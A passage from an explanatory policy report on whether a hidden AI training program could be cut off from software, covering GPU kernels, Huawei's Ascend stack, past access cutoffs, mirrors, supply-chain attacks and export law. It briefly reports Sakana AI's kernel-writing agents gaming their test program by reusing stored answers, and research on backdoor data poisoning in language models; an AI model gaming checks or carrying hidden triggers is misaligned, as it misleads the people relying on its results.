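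Much of the loss comes from the exponentials. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, which run on a separate unit. In a typical case, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix work. Version 2 does the two jobs largely one after the other, so the matrix units sit idle while the chip calculates exponentials. Version 3 alternates between two groups of tokens, calculating exponentials for one while the matrix units work on the other. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to 620–640 trillion. Much of the remaining gain came from using instructions introduced with the H100.

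Those instructions are also why version 3 doesn't run on a B200. Nvidia replaced them with new ones that keep their results in a different part of the chip, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. Version 2 still runs because it uses older, more general instructions that the B200 supports. In general, kernels that get closer to one chip's performance limit are more likely to fail on the next chip.

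The B200 also changed which part of the work was slowest. Its matrix units are twice as fast as the H100's, but its exponential unit is no faster, so the exponentials now take about as long as the matrix work in the forward pass. Version 4 has other parts of the chip compute 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a short polynomial, which is accurate enough for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's later B300 has an exponential unit twice as fast, which will probably make this trick less useful.

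Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards can't make full use of the data-centre Blackwell chips, which have an extra kind of memory and different matrix instructions. Newer code doesn't necessarily help owners of old chips. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the A100 and earlier chips can't use version 3's fast 8-bit arithmetic.

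### What a frozen copy loses

A frozen copy of the software doesn't slow down on the chips it was written for. A program that hid 10,000 H100s today, with working software, could expect the same speed from them in three years, apart from hardware failures. It would miss later improvements, which vary a lot in size. For example, one scheduling method in FlashAttention-4 starts the longest pieces of work first so that no processing unit finishes long after the others. Zadouri and colleagues measured gains of 4% to 14% from this method on an H200, and it also works in FlashAttention-3.

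FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for trying out new forms of attention, shows that software can improve and still fall behind. It originally reached about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on H100-generation chips, but only about 60% by the time it switched to FlashAttention-4, because FlashAttention-3 had improved faster.

Inference engines can improve much more. In September 2024 vLLM's developers compared version 0.6.0 with version 0.5.3 from July, running the same models on the same H100s. Throughput was 2.7 times as high for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8 times as high for a 70-billion-parameter one. Much of the gain came from cutting the time the GPU spent waiting for the CPU. These are the developers' own results, and few two-month periods bring such a large gain. But a program that kept using the July version would have needed nearly twice as many chips to generate synthetic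 data at the same rate with the larger model, unless its engineers found and fixed the problem themselves.

An outdated attention kernel slows training more when the texts are longer. In the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, attention makes up about 7% of the arithmetic for texts of 8,192 tokens and 55% for texts of 131,072 tokens. If a program trained this model on H100s with version 2 of the kernel instead of version 3, and everything else ran at 75% of the rated speed, the run would take about 8% longer with the shorter texts and 63% longer with the longer ones. Pretraining mostly uses short texts, so the slowdown would be tolerable. It would be a bigger problem in reinforcement learning for agents, whose tasks can involve very long texts.

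An old copy of the software becomes much less useful when the program buys new chips. Nvidia added support for the B200 in CUDA 12.8, released in January 2025, so a toolkit from 2024 can't compile programs specifically for that chip. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* similarly list operations added for a new chip, the Ascend 950PR. A hidden program would need recent software if it kept adding smuggled chips of the latest type, but not if it stayed with its original cluster.

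Many of the people who write the best kernels work with Nvidia. The papers for FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 each name six people, some of them Nvidia staff. H100s reached customers in late 2022, but FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024, so users of the open kernels had to wait well over a year for one that made good use of the chip. The gap was shorter for the B200. According to a summary on Dao's website, also called *FlashAttention-4*, the first code appeared eight months earlier, and its developers helped Nvidia add some of the techniques to cuDNN. The newest version of cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4, so a program that could download either one would lose little by not having the other.

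### Moving to another company's chips

Chinese developers have the most experience of replacing Nvidia's software, because American export controls restrict their access to its best chips. Huawei announced CANN along with its first Ascend chips in 2018, and published its own framework, MindSpore, in March 2020. In April 2021 a team led by Huawei reported using MindSpore to train PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. Even a large company therefore needed roughly three years from announcing its chips to a training run of that size, not counting its earlier work. Huawei doesn't seem to have published how many engineers it used.

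Baidu's PaddlePaddle, an open framework since 2016, is another substitute for PyTorch. Baidu says that pretraining the largest of its ERNIE 4.5 language models with PaddlePaddle used 47% of the chips' rated speed. The run is good evidence that a team can do without PyTorch, but it used Nvidia chips, so it isn't good evidence that a team can do without CUDA.

Huawei also offers an adapter, TorchNPU, that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend. It spares engineers from learning MindSpore, but Huawei has to update it whenever PyTorch changes. According to the documentation for Huawei's *torch-npu 2.14.0*, the adapter began to support PyTorch 2.10 on 30 April 2026, after that version of PyTorch came out in January. A compatibility table shows which versions of the adapter, PyTorch, CANN and Python work together. Huawei's *Open Source Updates* reports that CANN 8.5.0 changed the names and number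 of the packages that users install. Because these parts depend on one another, updating one can force a team to update the rest.

Even Huawei's researchers use the international open stack. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), which describes a 135-billion-parameter Huawei model, cites Megatron-LM, the original FlashAttention code, MindSpeed (Huawei's library for large-scale training on Ascend) and Huawei's documentation for running attention through PyTorch. Huawei trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reported using over 50% of their rated speed. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban a run. If the report is accurate, a developer can do a prohibited run without Nvidia's chips or CUDA.

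*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a more difficult case, a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their rated speed. The team used simulations to choose the model's dimensions, which reduced the number of expensive tests on the hardware. Much of the engineering went into expert parallelism and memory. The team reports that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

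These are Huawei's reports on its own chips, which is one reason to want independent confirmation. Another is an accusation that a different, smaller Pangu model was based on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI lab denied the accusation in July 2025.

#### DeepSeek's attempt

DeepSeek, an outside customer, fared much worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips after it released R1 in January. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) adds that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. R2 had been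 due to launch in May.

A summary of the same report on the forum SemiWiki, *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, lists unstable chips, slower links between chips and inferior software as weaknesses. It doesn't indicate how much each contributed, so the report isn't proof that CUDA can't be replaced. Better software can't make a slow link fast, but it can hide some of the delay, as DeepSeek's engineers did on the H800.

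The Pangu reports had appeared a few months earlier. If they are right, Ascend chips were good enough for a full training run of a large model, and the hardware alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's failure. Huawei's researchers had years of practice with the chips and could ask the people who designed them. DeepSeek's engineers were exceptionally good with Nvidia's chips, but had to learn Huawei's while also developing a new model. R2 may also have been harder to train than the Pangu models, and nobody outside the two companies has compared the runs.

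Percentages of rated speed don't separate the effect of the chip from the effect of the software either. A program that uses 50% of a chip rated at 300 trillion operations per second is slower than one that uses 30% of a chip rated at 1,000 trillion. The FlashAttention results separate the two effects much better because the chip stays the same while the software changes. On an H100, new software alone roughly doubled the speed of attention. No public study has made this comparison for an entire Ascend training run with independent measurements.

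#### Later models

In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's MindSpore software. This is a success for a company other than Huawei, but a smaller one than pretraining a large language model, because the larger part of GLM-Image started from an existing 9-billion-parameter language model.

DeepSeek has since released its V4 models, and Zhipu has released GLM-5 and its successors. Neither company seems to have published a detailed account of pretraining any of these language models on Chinese chips. Zhipu lists Ascend among the chips that can run GLM-5, but running a finished model is much easier than training it. Running it needs no backward pass, and a fault on one server usually interrupts only some answers, whereas a fault during training can stop a job on thousands of chips. Reports that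 a model "runs on Huawei" are therefore weak evidence that a secret program could train one on Huawei's chips.

### Open compilers and AI-written kernels

Huawei's long effort and DeepSeek's failure suggest that this layer is the hardest software in the stack to replace. The main counterargument is that fast code for a chip is becoming easier to write, first with open languages such as Triton and now with AI agents.

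In early 2026, Triton still looked like a weak substitute for hand-written kernels on the newest chips. Zadouri and colleagues found that FlashAttention-4's forward pass ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version's on a B200. The PyTorch team says that its Triton code could not express the techniques behind that speed, and that a general compiler can't easily discover them.

By September the gap had closed. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report an attention kernel written in TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers more control over the hardware. On a B200, it was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 tests. In the kind of attention language models use, where a token can't draw on later ones, it was 8.0% faster in the backward pass and 1.5% slower in the forward pass.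 Some of the gain comes from an approximation of the exponential that takes less computation, so the tests don't compare the languages alone.

The result shows that an open language can match the best hand-written kernels, but it may still take an expert to do so. Shah also worked on versions 3 and 4 of FlashAttention, and few teams could recruit someone with that experience. FlashAttention-4, however, makes it easier for other engineers to contribute. Its developers wrote it in a Python-based language, which cut the time to compile a forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5. They say that people with only a few months of GPU programming experience can now write useful extensions.

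Neither language replaces all of Nvidia's software. Both produce code in PTX, an intermediate language, which a proprietary Nvidia compiler then turns into the chip's final instructions. Nvidia doesn't publish a full description of those instructions, so an outsider replacing that compiler would first have to work them out. Writing a new attention kernel might take a few experts several months, but replacing the compiler and driver beneath it would be a much larger project. A secret program with Nvidia chips would have little reason to try while its copies of both still worked.

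Open compilers may matter more on other chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) reports that Huawei has published a version of Triton for Ascend and part of the compiler underneath it. Engineers who know Triton could write kernels for Huawei's chips without learning a new language. They would still have to tune the kernels, because a kernel that divides its work to suit an H100's memory may run poorly on an Ascend chip.

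#### What agents can do

Writing kernels suits AI agents because a kernel is short, and a computer can check both its answers and its speed within seconds. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. It also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. Google measured these gains itself, but they were made on code that skilled engineers had already optimized.

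*AVO* (2026) uses agents to search for better attention kernels for Blackwell chips. It describes FlashAttention-4 as already highly optimized and says that further gains require deep hardware expertise, trying many approaches, and repetitive debugging. Agents are well suited to the trial and debugging because they can work through hundreds of failed versions without a break. With agents doing this work, a secret program could recruit fewer kernel engineers.

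Automatic checks can also fail. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agents had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that some of these results were false, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited flaws in the test program. One kernel had reused correct answers left in memory instead of calculating them. Outsiders could catch the mistake because Sakana had published the code.

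Most of the evidence for AI-written kernels comes from Nvidia's chips and Google's own chips. *LiveCANNBench* (2026), a set of more than 400 programming tasks from real CANN projects, says that researchers have barely tested coding models on Huawei's software. Training data probably contains far less CANN code than CUDA code, though Huawei's release of the CANN source should help. For now, agents will probably help a program with Ascend chips less than one with Nvidia chips, even though the Ascend program would have more kernels to write and the Nvidia program can already download good ones.

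## What happened when access was cut off

Companies and governments have often cut off people's access to software, but as far as anyone knows, never to stop a secret AI program. Several well-documented cases give some idea of how users respond and how long they take to recover.

| Start | What the supplier withdrew | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Google's apps and direct Android updates | Huawei | Still in force |
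| July 2019 | Private projects on GitHub | Users in Iran, Syria and Crimea | 17 months for Iran |
| June 2020 | MATLAB | Two universities in Harbin, China | No end reported |
| May 2024 | Docker Hub | Users in Russia | A few days |
| October 2024 | Posts as maintainers of the Linux kernel | About a dozen Russian developers | Open-ended |
| May 2025 | Chip-design software | Customers in China | Five to six weeks |
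| June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | All customers | Nearly three weeks |

None of these users was running a secret frontier AI program. They worked openly, so they could complain to journalists, apply for a licence or advertise for programmers to write a substitute. A hidden team would find all of these harder. But the suppliers also knew whom to refuse. A government can't blacklist a program it doesn't know exists, so it would have to cut off a whole country or everyone.

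### Software that needs a licence key

The American company MathWorks sells MATLAB, a program for numerical work that many engineering courses depend on. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department added Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from providing American products to listed organizations without a licence. In the Federal Register (2020), the department accused Harbin Engineering University of acquiring American goods for the Chinese military.

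MathWorks told users at both universities that it could no longer give them technical or customer support, according to CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). One student said the ban would hurt some researchers because they could no longer publish papers using MATLAB. Another expected little effect on classes. CGTN is Chinese state television and had a reason to play down the damage, but Lew and Xue's *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* also reports that students had other options, including open-source software.

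Two mathematicians at Peking University started writing a substitute for MATLAB called Beitai Tianyuan. According to Peking University's *From “Firecracker” to Breakthrough* (2025), they had a working prototype within half a year, and more than 300 universities had adopted the program by 2024, though "adopted" could mean use in a single course. The university's account mentions one algorithm that runs faster on Tianyuan than on MATLAB but gives no wider comparison. Tongyuan, a Suzhou company that sells another alternative, shortened the work of replacing closed software by building its computing environment on Julia, an open-source programming language.

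The ban also had gaps. Beihang University in Beijing, under American sanctions for almost 20 years, still bought MATLAB through third parties, according to Lew's *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*.

Chip-design software is much harder to replace. Engineers use it to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a modern chip. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold 74% of the world market. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department restricted what all three could supply to China. Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter described in the Taipei Times (2025).

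Existing customers still had the tools on their machines. According to a Chinese news site cited in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), contracts usually run for two to three and a half years, and Synopsys issues a new licence key every year. The site expected customers to keep using the tools at least until their contracts ended. They could also use ready-made circuit designs they had already downloaded, but could not download more. All this assumes that Synopsys was still allowed to issue the yearly keys. If it wasn't, and renewal dates were spread evenly through the year, half the customers would have lost the tools within six months.

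That did not happen, because the department withdrew the restrictions at the start of July, as trade relations improved. Synopsys (2025) received a letter about the withdrawal on 2 July, and Cadence reported a similar one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Siemens had restored full access by 3 July, as its software chief announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025).

Even this short interruption had lasting effects. In September the head of Synopsys said that Chinese customers were still wary of multi-year commitments, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Cut 10% Staff by FY26* (2025). China provided 14.2% of the company's sales that quarter, so the ban also hurt Synopsys. The Straits Times' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* reported in August 2026 that Chinese chip companies had sped up work on their own tools in response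 to successive American restrictions.

How far these cases apply to a secret AI program depends on whether its software needs a license key. PyTorch, vLLM and Slurm don't need one, so no supplier can disable them by letting a key expire.

### A model that customers never hold

Customers of a hosted AI model have even less to fall back on than MATLAB users, because they send requests over the internet to a model that runs on the company's machines.

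On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company said it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

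The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Frenkel and Swanson write in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

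The order cut off access at once and left no copies in customers' hands. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A government trying to exclude one hidden user, without knowing who it was, would face a worse version of the same problem.

A secret program that relied on a hosted model to write its code or judge its data could therefore lose access overnight. It would keep whatever the model had already produced, such as software and synthetic text, and could switch to an open-weights model, though probably a weaker one. The order is good evidence that a government can switch off hosted AI, but it has no bearing on downloaded software, which runs without its developer's help.

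### The open and closed halves of Android

Huawei's loss of Google's services is the longest of these cases and the most useful for comparing open and closed software, because Android contains both. The basic operating system is open source, but Google's app store, maps, mail and the background services many apps rely on are closed. A phone maker needs Google's approval to install them.

After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped approving new Huawei phones and stopped supplying the company with updates directly. TechRadar's *Google cuts Huawei's Android access to app and security updates* quotes Google's assurance that its app store and malware scanner would keep working on existing Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using the open-source part of Android, according to Android Central's *Huawei soon losing access to Android updates, Google apps*. It would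 still get security fixes through the open-source project, but more slowly (Fortune, 2019).

| Huawei's step | Time after the ban |
|---|---|
| New phones with open-source Android | 4 months |
| First phones with its own system, HarmonyOS, partly built on Android code | About 2 years |
| A version without Android code | 5 years and 5 months |
| 100 million devices on the recent versions | 7 years and 6 months |

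The first two dates come from PhoneArena's *Number of users solidifies Huawei's HarmonyOS as a legitimate iOS and Android*. The last two come from Global Times' *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100 million devices*, which relies on Huawei and Chinese state media. Huawei could sell phones throughout those years because it had the open code, which it gradually replaced.

Losing the closed half of Android, which includes Google's app store, did Huawei far more damage. Outside China, few people want a phone without that store. In the second quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 24% of the Chinese smartphone market but only about 5% worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research figures in VietNamNet's *Huawei đạt cột mốc lịch sử*. Many phones in China had never had Google's services, so customers there missed them less.

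The Android case probably overstates how much a similar ban would hurt a secret AI program, which has no customers to lose and needs no app store. Like Huawei's engineers, however, the program would get fixes more slowly.

### Blocked accounts and lost posts

Most developers of open AI software keep their code on GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft. In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Users there lost their private projects and paid services, some without warning or a chance to download their work. They could still read and copy public projects. In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had given it a licence to restore full service in Iran.

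The sanctions therefore did the most harm to people's own unpublished work. Iranians could get PyTorch throughout, but a start-up there with its code in a private GitHub project had a serious problem. A secret program would presumably keep its private code on its own machines anyway.

In 2022, GitHub suspended accounts belonging to developers at sanctioned Russian companies, including the AI laboratory of Sberbank (now Sber). Sber later released GigaChat 3 Ultra, which runs on open inference engines, so losing the accounts clearly didn't cut it off from the software. This doesn't show how much time Sber lost, though.

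Docker Hub distributes containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. AI teams often use them because installing matching drivers, libraries and frameworks by hand is slow. At the end of May 2024, the site began refusing requests from Russian addresses, with a message citing American export rules. Russian hosting companies set up mirrors, servers that pass on copies of the same files, and programmers could switch to one by changing a line or two of settings. Docker Hub restored access within days, after the mirrors were already running.

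In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux project's leaders, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of maintainers, the people who review changes to each part of the kernel. The developers lost that role but not access to the project's files. Kroah-Hartman cited "compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Another senior developer later explained that the issue was employment by companies under American sanctions.

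The developers could still download, change and run Linux, but they lost their say in what went into the official version. Russia's digital ministry talked of building an alternative Linux community with other countries, but it doesn't seem to have produced one that rivals the original. A hidden team would never have had a maintainer's post to lose, because maintainers have to discuss their work in public.

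### Mirrors, archives and ordinary copies

The short Docker Hub outage was easy to get through because other people had copies, as is normal for open software. Nearly all these projects manage their code with Git, which by default gives every developer who copies a project its entire history. Any of those developers could put the project back online if GitHub closed.

Python programmers get most of their libraries from PyPI, the public Python Package Index. Universities and companies in many countries run full mirrors of it, mostly to speed up downloads. Tsinghua University in Beijing runs one. The index takes up tens of terabytes, and a one-gigabit connection can copy about ten terabytes a day.

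Some organizations keep long-term copies of public code. Software Heritage, an archive started by the French research institute Inria, collects code from hundreds of millions of projects. GitHub put 21 terabytes of public code on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The film dates from February 2020, so it would contain an early version of PyTorch but neither vLLM nor TorchTitan, which didn't exist yet. Someone training a large model today would need a recent archive more than one that is safe from fire or war.

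Package indexes can still be a weak point for people who download every package afresh. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew more than 270 of his packages from npm, the main index for JavaScript, after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added spaces to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it indirectly and could no longer be built. Another programmer published a replacement within about ten minutes, but many projects required the exact version that had been withdrawn, and npm restored it a couple of hours later. Anyone working from a saved copy would not have been affected.

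Hugging Face's website, the equivalent for models and datasets, has already been cut off in China for a long period. Semafor reported in October 2023 that users there could no longer reach the site, apparently because the Chinese authorities were blocking it. Volunteers run a mirror, and Alibaba has a similar site called ModelScope. Chinese companies have since become some of the most prolific publishers of open models, both on Hugging Face and on Chinese sites. The block seems to have been only a minor inconvenience to them, though they had large domestic companies that could host the files.

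Large corpora take longer to copy than code. At about four bytes per token, the 6.3 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC take up 25 terabytes, which the same connection could download in a little over two days. States would probably debate an AI treaty in public for months before it took effect, which would leave enough time to copy a dataset of this size.

Popular files are the most likely to survive. A corpus that hundreds of groups have downloaded is almost impossible to lose, while a specialized set of reinforcement-learning tasks uploaded last week may exist in only a few places. Copies can also survive legal pressure. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 mostly copyrighted books, to remove it, but people kept sharing copies elsewhere.

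### What Nvidia's purchases would let it stop

Nvidia already makes the CUDA software, Megatron-LM and most of the chips. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the main developer of the job scheduler Slurm. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The deal with Hugging Face would give Nvidia the field's largest distribution point. When the deal was announced, users had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on the site, according to Nvidia figures reported in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to models, software and cloud services from across the industry and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock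 Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

The US Justice Department is asking about both deals. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report of 28 October 2026 summarized in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The purchase of SchedMD had worried AI specialists who depend on Slurm, and Nvidia has pledged to keep the software open and supported. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* adds that the questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and may lead to no action.

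The department's concern is competition, but the same powers would matter if a government wanted to withhold AI software. As the owner, Nvidia could close accounts, remove datasets from the site or require users to identify themselves before downloading. It could also stop updating Slurm, update it only for customers, or decline to answer questions from users in certain countries. Hugging Face and SchedMD were American companies, already subject to American law, before Nvidia bought them, but now one company could take all these steps together.

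Cutting off access would not affect copies that people already have. If Nvidia closed later versions of Slurm, other users could keep developing the last open one, as happened with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. Its owner, HashiCorp, adopted a more restrictive licence in August 2023, and a group of companies released their own continuation, OpenTofu, five months later. Slurm has many users with the money and skill to do the same, including national laboratories.

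Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep all this available, since people who download free models and training software often run them on its chips. A treaty that relied on Nvidia to restrict downloads would have to overcome that interest. Nvidia has stronger reasons to disadvantage makers of competing chips, and a program using Huawei chips might be affected before one using Nvidia chips. For example, new features in Slurm might work well only on Nvidia's hardware.

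### Tampering instead of refusing

Someone who can't stop a secret AI program from downloading a file could try to damage the file instead. Criminals and spies already do this, but research on its effects suggests that it would be a poor and dangerous way to enforce a treaty.

#### Compromised packages

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn 2021) reviews attacks on shared software. In at least 40 cases between 2017 and 2020, attackers put malicious packages on PyPI under names similar to those of popular ones, and one attacker got more than half a million downloads. Accidental flaws also spread through shared software. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in NumPy, a library that most machine-learning frameworks rely on, that let attackers run any code on a victim's machine.

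In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component that PyTorch's test versions needed. For about five days, Linux users who installed a test version got the malicious package instead, and it copied private keys and other files from their computers. The stable releases were not affected.

The most patient known attempt was against xz, a small compression tool in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added a hidden way into other people's computers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the altered code before it had reached most stable systems. Because anyone can inspect public code, a stranger with luck and persistence can find such a fault,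 so attackers can't count on going unnoticed.

Attempts to limit the damage to one country have gone badly too. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the developer of a JavaScript package called node-ipc added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Other popular tools included the package, so many people received the code without choosing it. An anonymous post claimed that an American human-rights group had lost data on a server in Belarus. The claim is unconfirmed, but code that uses internet addresses to infer its victims' nationality could easily make such a mistake.

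#### Poisoned data

Small amounts of bad data can give a model a specific hidden fault. In 2023 a team led by Carlini showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of two large image datasets for $60. The datasets were lists of web addresses, some of which were for sale. Corpora such as FineWeb are less exposed to this attack because they contain the text itself.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

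These results are alarming for ordinary users, but they would help little against a secret program. A model with this kind of fault works normally until the phrase appears in its input. Slowing the program down would require damaging the model's general ability, which is much harder. Scrambled text hardly hurt the larger models in Mohri and colleagues' tests. Convincing false text might do more harm, but if it can get past a good filter, it can also mislead the students, doctors and companies who use models trained on the same corpus.

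Corrupting a file next year would also do nothing to a copy saved today. Users can detect changes immediately by comparing a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. Lohn found that machine-learning libraries rarely made this check in 2021 and sometimes used a method that experts had known for 15 years to be broken. Corruption would therefore hurt universities and start-ups that install the newest version every week sooner than a cautious program with an old copy.

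Lohn recommends that the United States open international talks on which shared resources should be off limits to attack, starting with datasets for self-driving cars, where the victims would mostly be civilians. He also warns against cutting rivals off from sites such as GitHub, because they may build their own. China has tried to establish domestic alternatives such as Gitee. Gitee dates from 2013, well before GitHub's restrictions, but China's industry ministry chose it in 2020 to build a national open-source platform. If Chinese developers moved there for good, American authorities would have less to withhold and less chance of seeing their work.

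## What laws, licences and proposed treaties allow

Anyone in the United States may generally put training software online without asking the government, even though people in China, Russia and Iran can then download it. American export law covers many kinds of software but mostly stops applying to a program once it is public.

### Why American export law exempts published software

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Section 734.7 counts software as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. Published software is normally outside the regulations. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that this applies to compiled programs too, and that European Union rules have a similar exclusion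 for software "in the public domain".

The exclusion only covers the version that is public. *Open and controlled* (2026), a guide by the French consultancy inno3, notes that private branches and restricted repositories can still fall under the regulations. Sharing a password or licence key can also count as an export if the sender knows it will release controlled software, according to the Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*.

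CMake is a free program that prepares source code for compiling on different systems, and PyTorch's developers use it. In *authority concerns on trade issues about US EAR*, users asked the project whether CMake was subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether it fell under category 0D521, and whether exporting it to China required a licence. In January 2020 the US government had used that category to control software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, which CMake doesn't do. The users also referred to "such AI software", so they had probably sent the same questions to several projects.

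Kitware, the American company that maintains CMake, listed it as not subject to the EAR in its *Export Control Product Classification Matrix* (2012), citing section 734.7. For consulting, training courses and the "Pro" versions of two other products, the matrix gives only an instruction to contact a Kitware representative. Someone in China could therefore download CMake without permission but might need it to get help from the engineers who wrote the software. A secret AI program could likewise have a copy of PyTorch but would have more trouble getting help from its developers.

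#### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Someone who publishes source code that uses a non-standard encryption method has to notify the authorities by email, as the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains, but doesn't have to wait for permission. Public source code that uses a standard method is exempt.

This lenient rule followed a long dispute. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code can be a form of expression, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it made people get government approval before they spoke. inno3 credits this case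 and *Junger v. Daley* (2000) with forcing the government to exempt published encryption code.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than this account suggests. The appeals court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling had also covered only source code, which programmers write partly for one another, and did not decide whether compiled programs were protected. The *Junger* court agreed that the constitution protects source code, but said that national security could still justify some regulation.

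A ban on publishing PyTorch's source code would therefore probably lead to a serious free-speech case, with an uncertain outcome. The government might find it easier to defend a ban on publishing model weights, because they are billions of numbers that explain nothing to a human reader. No American court seems to have decided whether publishing weights is speech.

#### Whether the exemption could shrink

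The Commerce Department wrote the exemption into its regulations and could narrow it, as it has already done for guns. Since 2020, its controls have covered files that let a machine produce certain firearm parts, even after someone posts the files online. The Linux Foundation says that extending the EAR to published software in general would be a major policy shift, and that it knew of no discussion of this.

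The State Department's separate rules for weapons are stricter. Sivakumar points out in *Publication is not a Panacea* that posting weapons information online doesn't by itself free it from those rules, because the publisher may need the department's authorization first. If the government moved some training software onto the weapons list, it would have more power over its publication, though programmers could still sue.

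In April 2025 the consultant Ansgar Baums predicted a crackdown on open-source technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control Crackdown on Open Source Tech Consultant Says* (2025). Lawmakers already feared that RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, would help China evade export controls. As of December 2026, the United States does not seem to have adopted a rule against published training software.

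One reason for the restraint is that the law authorizing the EAR requires officials to consider, before controlling an emerging technology, whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that agencies have imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective.

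PyTorch does badly on all these questions because Huawei and Baidu have their own frameworks, American researchers depend on it, and copies are widespread. The answers could differ for an unreleased library written for a chip not yet on sale. Foreign rivals might have nothing similar, few Americans would depend on it, and its developer might hold the only copies.

### The controls America did adopt

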